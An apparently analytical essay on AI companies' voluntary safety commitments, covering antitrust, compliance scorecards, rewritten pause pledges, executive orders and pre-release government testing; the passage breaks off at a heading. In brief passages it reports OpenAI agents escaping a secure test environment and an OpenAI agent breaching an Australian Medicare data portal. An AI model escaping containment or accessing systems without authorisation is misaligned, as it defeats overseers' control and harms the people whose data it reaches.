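A company that acts alone runs much less risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Companies do sometimes accept a costly delay when no agreement binds their rivals to do the same. OpenAI, for example, paused training for a second time that September after its agents escaped a secure test environment, Fortune reported.

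Not everyone thinks the companies need an antitrust waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and points to several existing routes with different degrees of protection. Most of the antitrust experts on a panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, perhaps through business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One panellist said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

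Companies currently have little guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that the previous administration had withdrawn the federal guidelines without replacing them. The agencies have been working on new ones, which could reassure companies about federal enforcement, but neither guidelines nor a review letter would stop subscribers from suing.

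Congress or a state could offer more protection. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports one attempt in Congress. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state can authorise companies to coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. Under a long-standing doctrine, that law generally doesn't apply to private conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. The supervision would matter as much as the immunity, because a public official could notice if the companies began coordinating to protect their profits instead.

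FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

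That suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down would suit whichever companies were already ahead. But it applies far less to sharing a method for testing models than to holding back products. The promise to hire an auditor also carries less risk, because hiring one doesn't limit what a company may sell. That risk would grow if all six companies gave one auditor the power to delay their releases. Felstead thinks separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend than an open pact, though the commitments could still work like a joint restraint.

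### Promises made under the threat of a law

Companies may keep a pledge without punishing one another if they fear that breaking it would lead to a law they would like even less. Looking back on this research in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. He wrote that they also need impartial checks on compliance.

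The deterrence formula can include the threat of a new law. If the law would cost the company $2 billion, and public exposure of a breach would make Congress 10 percentage points more likely to pass it, the threat adds $200 million to the penalty for being caught. In the example of the two-week delay, this would be enough to deter the breach even if the company lost no customers.

The threat of legislation works only if the company's behaviour can change what legislators do. It gives the company no reason to keep its promise if legislators will never pass a law or are certain to pass one. President Trump's opposition to federal legislation weakens the threat while he can veto a bill, though a state legislature could still act. The company must also dislike the law. Amodei says Anthropic has long advocated "well-considered regulation", and the threat of a law won't deter a company that wants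 it.

New rules would bind careful companies as well as careless ones, so this penalty is also shared. But with only six signatories, one exposed breach might be enough to change legislators' minds. That was much less likely in Responsible Care, which had well over a hundred companies.

If a pledge leads legislators to drop their bill, companies no longer face the threat of legislation that backed the pledge. Legislators could guard against this by drafting the bill at the same time as the pledge and scheduling a vote, which they would cancel only if the companies had published evidence that they were keeping their promises.

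## Checking whether companies have kept their promises

To check a company's promise, an outside evaluator has to turn it into a question they can answer from published evidence. "Does the company protect its model weights?" is too broad, because two careful people could read the same documents and disagree. "Has the company said that only staff who need the weights for their work can access them?" is narrow enough that both would usually give the same answer.

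A narrow question of this kind is called an indicator. Few scorecards follow every step of a good evaluation. Ideally, the evaluator writes the indicators and decides what counts as a pass before looking at any company, then collects evidence up to a fixed date and shows each company its draft score so that it can point to documents the evaluator missed. If no evidence turns up, the evaluator should make clear in the published result whether the company failed to do what it promised or only failed to say whether it had.

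### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments. The researchers scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 indicators, two to seven for each promise. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own published documents showed that it had done what the text described, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. They stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

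Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. They attributed the disagreements mainly to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven documentation. They also refined their criteria as they went, which is understandable with such vague promises but leaves more room for judgement than fixing them in advance would.

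The average score was 53%, or 52% according to the abstract Wang and colleagues published that October. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, took the top six places.

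Companies did best on marking AI-made sound and images, averaging 92%, but a company that made no such content automatically got full marks. The eight companies that did make sound or images averaged 84%. Anthropic got four of its 24 points automatically, and without those four indicators it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, whichever of the paper's two averages is used, 17% or 23%. The averages differ because the text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, while the table of scores gives it full marks. The promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses had the next lowest average, 34%, which is odd because a company that offers a reward has every reason to advertise it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the dangers on the White House's list.

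### One indicator, from promise to score

In 2023 the companies promised to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues passed a company only if it described limits on access to the weights themselves, not just to code or data.

OpenAI passed because it described a secure research environment with access controls. Anthropic's safety framework mentioned tools for managing access but did not specifically say that these tools restricted access to the weights, so it scored zero. Amazon also scored zero, because the researchers found nothing on the subject.

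Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without telling anybody. The scores therefore don't show that anyone at Anthropic or Amazon can copy the weights, and it is safer to read them as minimums. OpenAI documented 83% of what it promised and Apple 13%, but either might have done more. Some companies may also have had good reasons for saying little, since describing in detail how they guard their weights could help a thief.

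A point also doesn't prove that a company behaved well, because the researchers had to take companies' statements as true and gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse material. The scores can't show that the pledge changed anything, either. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies would want to advertise that anyway.

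Separate labels for "documented", "contradicted" and "undisclosed" would make these scores easier to interpret, as would asking the companies directly. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked them in 2024, and six of the seven original signatories replied. Wang and colleagues don't describe doing this in their method. A company that doesn't reply might still have kept its promise, but it can no longer say that the evaluator overlooked the evidence.

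### What the 2026 scorecards measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute sent each company a survey, and five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The experts failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

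Compared with the earlier results, Anthropic and OpenAI have swapped places, and Meta, which earned two-thirds of the points for the 2023 commitments, now has a poor grade. The two sets of evidence are seventeen months apart, but they differ more in what they measure. Wang and colleagues looked for signs that a company had done what it promised, while the institute's experts judged whether its practices were good enough. A company could therefore keep a weak promise in full and still get a D from the institute.

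The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and some of its indicators reflect that. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, though the White House and Seoul pledges included no such commitment. The evidence for each indicator, which the institute publishes, is therefore a better guide than the overall grade to whether a company kept its word. However, the institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims.

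Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another safety index on 1 December. It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This helps people choose a model, but a company could rank first even if it had broken its promises about audits.

A scorecard can also mix up what a company promised with what its critics wanted. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general required the company's non-profit foundation to add one director from outside the for-profit company's board within a year, and the foundation did so about six weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, concluded that the foundation had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent", because nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards. That is a fair criticism of the agreement, but OpenAI kept this part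 of it, and a scorecard should record the two judgements separately.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check because the framework was due by the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025.

Twelve of the 20 signatories have published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are harder to classify because IBM summarised its existing rules without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

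The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Z.ai did, and the institute describes its approach as deferring to government guidance. That isn't what Z.ai promised in Seoul, though it might be a reasonable policy for a company under Chinese regulation.

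xAI published a draft in time for the summit and said that a revised version would follow within three months. It took about six. The institute's experts later found that xAI had no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. The Seoul signatories had promised to say in advance what they would do if a model crossed a threshold, so xAI would pass an indicator for publishing a framework and fail one for what the framework had to contain.

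### Google's late report and OpenAI's missing fifth

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. In 2023 it had promised to publish a report on safety tests and capabilities with every significant new public release. It did not publish one for this model until mid-April, and the first version was short.

Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety beforehand, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. But the public was already using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the 2023 text made no exception for experimental releases. The fairest score is probably "kept late". The three-week delay matters because people most need a safety report when they are deciding whether to start using a model.

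In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team the following May, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power, and people familiar with its work told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

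OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. In August 2024 Sam Altman described the promise as allocating at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company.

This version is weaker than the original in some ways but not all. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and has 1,000 now. The first promise came to 20 units in total. The second could come to 200, but "safety efforts" might include routine work such as filtering harmful requests, which OpenAI would have to do anyway to sell its products. Outsiders can't check either version without figures that only OpenAI has. The original four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that the promise isn't yet due. A careful evaluator would record the promise's status as undisclosed and note the testimony against the company.

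### When a company rewrites its promise

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. This implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no such commitment.

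Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example of the third, it cited a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible". Anthropic now lists some of its former commitments as recommendations for the whole industry. It has also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "public goals" rather than "hard commitments".

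Anthropic's old promise to pause was less firm than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that would have let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. They criticise Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the pause was binding, and they worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. On balance, though, they would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain a written promise it won't follow. They add that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards.

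The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise by an AI company worthless.

Whether Anthropic broke its promise to pause depends on what counts as a breach. It had kept an earlier part of the policy, introducing stricter safeguards in May 2025 as its models grew more capable. It withdrew the promise before it reached the higher levels, where pausing would have been hardest. "Withdrawn before it fell due" is a more accurate score than "kept" or "broken", though that is little comfort to anyone who relied on the promise.

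But Anthropic also signed the Seoul pledge, which it can't change by editing its own framework. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. If Anthropic published a risk report that called a danger unacceptable and released the model anyway, that would be hard to reconcile with its promise to the British and South Korean governments.

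According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have joined Anthropic in weakening or dropping promises to pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and first check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google argued that its precautions would protect society only if other developers took similar ones, and said its own adoption of them might depend on that. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

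A company in a race has a reason to make its safety promises conditional on its rivals doing the same, but conditional promises are harder to check. To decide whether OpenAI had broken one, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI did, what its rivals did, and whether the companies' safeguards were comparable.

### How long companies take to report an incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not learn of the breach until September.

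The delay does not appear to have broken any voluntary promise. The 2023 signatories promised only to "work toward" sharing information about dangers with governments, and gave no deadline. In the Future of Life Institute's survey that spring, OpenAI had said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. It regularly publishes reports about people who misuse its models, but an agent's break-in raises questions about the company's own conduct, which those reports don't cover.

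By comparison, California's law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's will give them 72 hours. A breach that injured nobody might fall outside both laws' definitions of an incident. Even so, legislators seem to think companies can reasonably report within these deadlines, and two months or more is much longer.

An evaluator should record four dates for each incident: when it happened, when the company noticed it, when the company told those affected, and when it told the public. A long delay before the company noticed suggests poor monitoring, and a long delay between noticing and telling others suggests reluctance to disclose. Usually only the company knows when it noticed, so a promise to report incidents is much easier to check if it includes a promise to publish that date.

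### Scoring the auditor promise

On 1 January 2027 an evaluator could score the six signatories of the 2026 accord on five indicators:

- The company has said that it hired an external auditor, and when.
- It has named the auditor.
- It has described what the auditor will examine, and whether this includes test records.
- It has disclosed any other income the auditor earns from it.
- It has given a date for the auditor to finish.

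The accord requires only the hiring, so a company would break its promise only by failing the first indicator. Readers could use the other four to judge how much the announcement is worth. Of the two imaginary signatories, Alder could pass all five by publishing the main terms of its contract. Birch would probably announce its consultancy prominently but provide no information for the last three.

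A company's silence on the first indicator would not prove a breach, since the accord doesn't require it to announce the hiring. The evaluator should therefore write to all six companies in December and publish their replies, including any refusals. These questions are reasonable, since the Future of Life Institute's survey already asked companies about their financial ties to outside testers. Its experts found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

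The evaluator should also check whether the contract is new. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's policy already provides for a third party to review each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. If a signatory presented an existing arrangement as its audit under the accord, it might satisfy the wording without adding any oversight.

### Signs that a pledge is failing

Outsiders can often see signs that a company is backing away from a pledge, such as an unannounced edit, well before they can prove a breach. In early 2025, a watchdog group noticed that Anthropic had removed material about the 2023 commitments from its website. Anthropic said that it remained committed to them and would make this clearer. It is more open about changes to its own safety framework. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February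 and 8 July 2026. The company's website has marked-up comparisons for several of the recent versions, but lists none for version 3.0, which removed the pause. Saving a copy of a promise on the day a company makes it lets outsiders check it later.

Missed dates are easier to spot. A single delay may mean only that the work was harder than expected. It is more worrying when a company sets a new date and misses that too, or, like Mistral, offers no new date.

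A company can also narrow a definition so that its promise applies later or to fewer models. Anthropic's old policy required it to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one, which Williams and Freund point out had previously marked the next level up. There may be good technical reasons for such a change, but an evaluator should apply both definitions and report any model that meets only the old one.

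Finally, a company may report that it did something without giving the results or scope. Amazon said it had used several kinds of red-teaming on its Nova models but did not publish the findings, so Wang and colleagues gave it no point for reporting adversarial tests. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws as evidence that it had kept its promise, but did not say whether they covered its AI systems.

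## What a president can and cannot compel by executive order

Federal agencies have to follow an executive order because they work for the president, but an order binds private companies only where an act of Congress or the Constitution gives the president power over them. If an evaluator showed that a company had skipped a promised safety test, the president would need that power to order the company to run it.

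Suppose a mayor sends the city's food inspectors a memo telling them to visit every restaurant by June. The inspectors have to go, but a restaurant has to let them in only if a city law requires it. A diner who falls ill in July after a missed inspection can't sue over the memo, because it gave diners no rights.

### Where the power has to come from

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to halt steel production, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three, holding that no statute allowed the seizure and that the president's power as commander-in-chief did not extend to taking over steel mills at home. In a separate opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice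 Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants.

*Youngstown* protects companies from commands, but it does much less to limit how a president directs agencies' own conduct. In 2026 Anthropic argued that President Trump had no authority to direct every federal agency to stop using its technology. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) because Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers, though it ruled for the company on other grounds. A president can also tell prosecutors which existing crimes to focus on. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the June 2026 order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break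 into computers, which was already illegal.

If the Commerce Department misses a deadline in an executive order, the president can dismiss the secretary. A citizen can't ask a judge to enforce the deadline, because orders usually include a clause denying outsiders any enforceable right. The clause doesn't protect officials who act unlawfully. The steel companies and Anthropic could sue because they relied on statutes and the Constitution, and because the government had harmed them directly.

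### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden's order of October 2023 is the best test of these limits because it was meant to bind developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether industry can meet the country's defence needs. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is tiny compared with the $96 million that the company in the earlier example might gain by skipping two weeks of tests, but an executive might take prison more seriously.

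Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the order's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, so the reporting duty was aimed at the next generation of models. Companies also had to report the location and capacity of any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. In theory, a cluster of that size could reach the model threshold in under twelve days.

Until the government had written guidance on testing, the order required a company to hand over the results of any relevant tests it had carried out. It did not let officials block a release. A company that had run no tests would have had to file an embarrassing report, but it could still have launched its model. The news site PPC Land therefore overstates the order when it describes it as requiring developers to test their models and share the results before release.

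The Commerce Department began with a survey of developers in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on training they planned for the next six months and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. It expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. The rule was still unfinished when President Biden left office. Since the Defense Production Act restricts publication of what companies submit in confidence, the reports would have been little use to outsiders trying to check the 2023 commitments.

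No court decided whether the act authorized these requirements. Officials have often used it to survey an industry, but a standing duty to report on safety tests is further from its usual purpose, and a developer could have argued that Congress never meant it to be used for supervising a product continuously. Perhaps no developer thought this argument worth making, since reporting was little burden and several had already promised the White House something similar.

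### What ended on 20 January 2025

When President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, the reporting duty ended at once and the proposed rule lost its purpose. His administration called the requirements "unnecessarily burdensome", according to PPC Land. Three days later, he issued a second order directing agencies to review everything they had done under President Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

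Some of the agencies' work survived the review. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute to carry out its part of the order. The new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept its role in testing models. Federal agencies kept their chief AI officers, and companies could still use the government's published technical guidance. By May 2026 the administration had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to assess models before release. The June 2026 order then invited developers to do voluntarily much of what President Biden had tried to make compulsory.

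A finished rule might have lasted longer than the order, but perhaps not much longer. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a separate rule restricting exports of advanced chips and of the weights of some powerful models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Ways to make refusal expensive

A president who can't order a company to keep a promise may still be able to penalize it for refusing, most directly through government contracts. A 1949 statute lets the president set policies for buying goods and services economically and efficiently, and agencies can write conditions into their contracts. In July 2025, for example, President Trump ordered agencies not to use AI models with ideological biases, which affects any developer that wants federal customers.

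However, the contract conditions need a reasonable link to the purchase. When President Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19, several appeals courts blocked the requirement because they doubted that the 1949 statute authorized it. A company can also avoid the conditions by turning down the contract.

Export controls have a firmer legal basis, because a 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive technology abroad. In principle, officials could refuse a licence to a developer that protected its model weights badly. But the controls apply only to exports, so officials can't use them to make a company test a model it sells only to Americans, and they generally don't cover weights a company has already published for anyone to download.

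The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives a president little control over an American developer's dealings with American customers. It lets a president who has declared an emergency restrict dealings in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Executive Order 14110 used the act to seek reports on foreign customers who rented American computers to train powerful models.

The Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to fill government orders before those of other customers. Nobody has established whether officials could use that power to make a developer supply a model on terms the developer had refused, or retrain a model to behave differently.

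A president can pressure companies without a statute. The 2023 commitments came out of White House invitations that a company would have found awkward to decline. In 2026, according to people cited by CNBC and relayed by PPC Land, Anthropic told the European Commission that it needed American permission before sharing its Mythos model. It is unclear whether any law required this. Officials may persuade, but the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that they may not use threats of punishment to suppress speech. The more basic weakness of pressure is that a company can agree in public and do very little afterwards, and a president with no other tool can't do much about it.

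### Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute in 2026 tested several of these powers. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, had given Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms banned the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

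The Department of War wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with labeling it a danger to national security.

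Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. If the measures stood, it expected to lose at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would be at least twenty times what the agreement could have brought in each year. Anthropic was suing over its losses and so had reason to estimate them generously, but the government offered no evidence against the figures.

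On 27 August Judge Rita Lin set the measures aside. She found that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the company should have had a chance to respond first, and that the statute Hegseth cited, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, did not apply. A senior official had weakened the government's case by emailing Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the judge's final order blocks the measures permanently but leaves the department free to stop using Claude.

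The department had also excluded Anthropic under a broader statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review exclusions under that act, and on 25 September it upheld this one by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. The act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic could not turn Claude off remotely, but it shaped the behaviour of each new version through training, and the department would need new versions.

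On that reading, the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests could also count as evidence of a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant deceptive sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But Judge Lin thought officials were punishing Anthropic's speech, while the majority thought they had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. A future president who wants to penalise a developer will presumably document a disagreement about contract terms and say less on social media.

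Hegseth's ban on unrelated business remains blocked, but the exclusion from the department's own systems remains in force. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to base a forecast on.

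Even the narrower exclusion could reduce the use of Anthropic's products outside the department's systems. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using those products entirely. Stopping might be simpler for a contractor than proving to officials which of its projects had used Claude.

The dispute shows that the government can impose a cost far larger than the contract it cancels. Even that may not be enough, since Anthropic gave up the business and kept its two limits. The department was trying to make the company abandon a safety restriction, and government contract law does not reserve this leverage for officials who want companies to keep such restrictions.

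### Speed, reversal and favouritism

The best defence of executive orders is that they work quickly. President Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers, while Congress has still not passed a comparable requirement. Orders also give agencies a reason to hire people who understand the models, and some of that expertise outlasted Biden's order. If Congress does legislate, enforcing the law will require inspectors who already know how to interpret test results.

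That is a good argument for orders that build up agencies, but a weak one for orders meant to bind companies. A developer that expects the next president to revoke a reporting duty has little reason to reorganise its work around it, and might prefer to delay complying or to challenge the duty in court.

Selective use is a more serious problem than reversal, because officials choose whose contracts to cancel. Anthropic argues in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that the appeals court's decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Thayer (2026) sides with the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objecting that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He has a point about what the armed forces should buy,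 but his argument supports choosing another supplier, which Judge Lin's ruling allowed. It hardly justifies telling contractors to end unrelated business.

Anthropic signed the 2026 accord four days after losing in the appeals court. There is no evidence that the defeat influenced its decision, and its policy already provided for outside review. Still, a company in that position had more reason than most to stay on good terms with the White House, so it is harder to tell how voluntary the signature was.

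President Trump could not make the accord's promise to hire an external auditor legally binding just by ordering the six companies to keep it. But he could tell agencies to buy AI models only from developers that had completed an independent audit. This requirement would relate to the purchase much more closely than the one in the vaccination case did, since an agency has an obvious interest in whether the models it uses are secure. The contract could also add terms the accord lacks, such as a deadline for the audit and a ban on auditors who earn other income from the company.

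Birch, the imaginary signatory whose outside consultancy only reads Birch's policies, would then have to commission a real audit or give up its federal sales. If it falsely certified that it had complied, it could owe damages for defrauding the government. But a developer with few federal customers could ignore the requirement, and officials could waive it for a company they liked.

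## Why companies hesitate to share unreleased models with government

An unreleased model may be the most valuable thing a developer owns. A president has no general power to demand it, so officials who want to test it for dangers mostly have to ask the company. Several American developers have agreed since 2024, and the June 2026 order was meant to make such requests routine.

### What companies had already agreed to share

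In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

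Developers sometimes gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, as SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* notes. A model trained to refuse questions about hacking may still be able to answer them, and a tester who sees only refusals can't tell whether it can.

The agreements show that companies will let officials examine an unreleased model on terms the companies negotiate. They are weaker evidence of how deep the access went. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the two 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

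### The June 2026 order, step by step

The order's section on frontier models covers only one danger, a model's ability to attack computer systems. It would not cover a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

According to the Federal Register, agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking ability and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the company can offer the government up to 30 days of early access. The company and officials together choose the "trusted partners" that get the model next. A power company, for example, could use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before criminals had the same tool.

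The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does, and the order sets no limit on the time between the two.

The order's clause on mandatory licensing only stops officials from citing the section on frontier models as their authority for requiring a licence. They keep whatever powers other laws give them, and they used one ten days later.

### The unpublished framework

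The framework that agencies finished at the start of August isn't classified, but a White House official said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in Lawfare, said the public still did not know which models the framework covers or who can see it.

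Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports their account that it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release, not early versions.

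It is less clear which companies have joined. Nolan reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. OpenAI said in June that it would comply with the order, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. But a company that accepts the framework in general can still decide model by model what to submit.

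Smaller developers have a different problem, because officials may not have briefed them on the framework. A company without a briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Open-source developers mostly missed the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), and a coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the text. Some of these developers worry that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, according to Nolan.

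### Conner's argument that this is licensing

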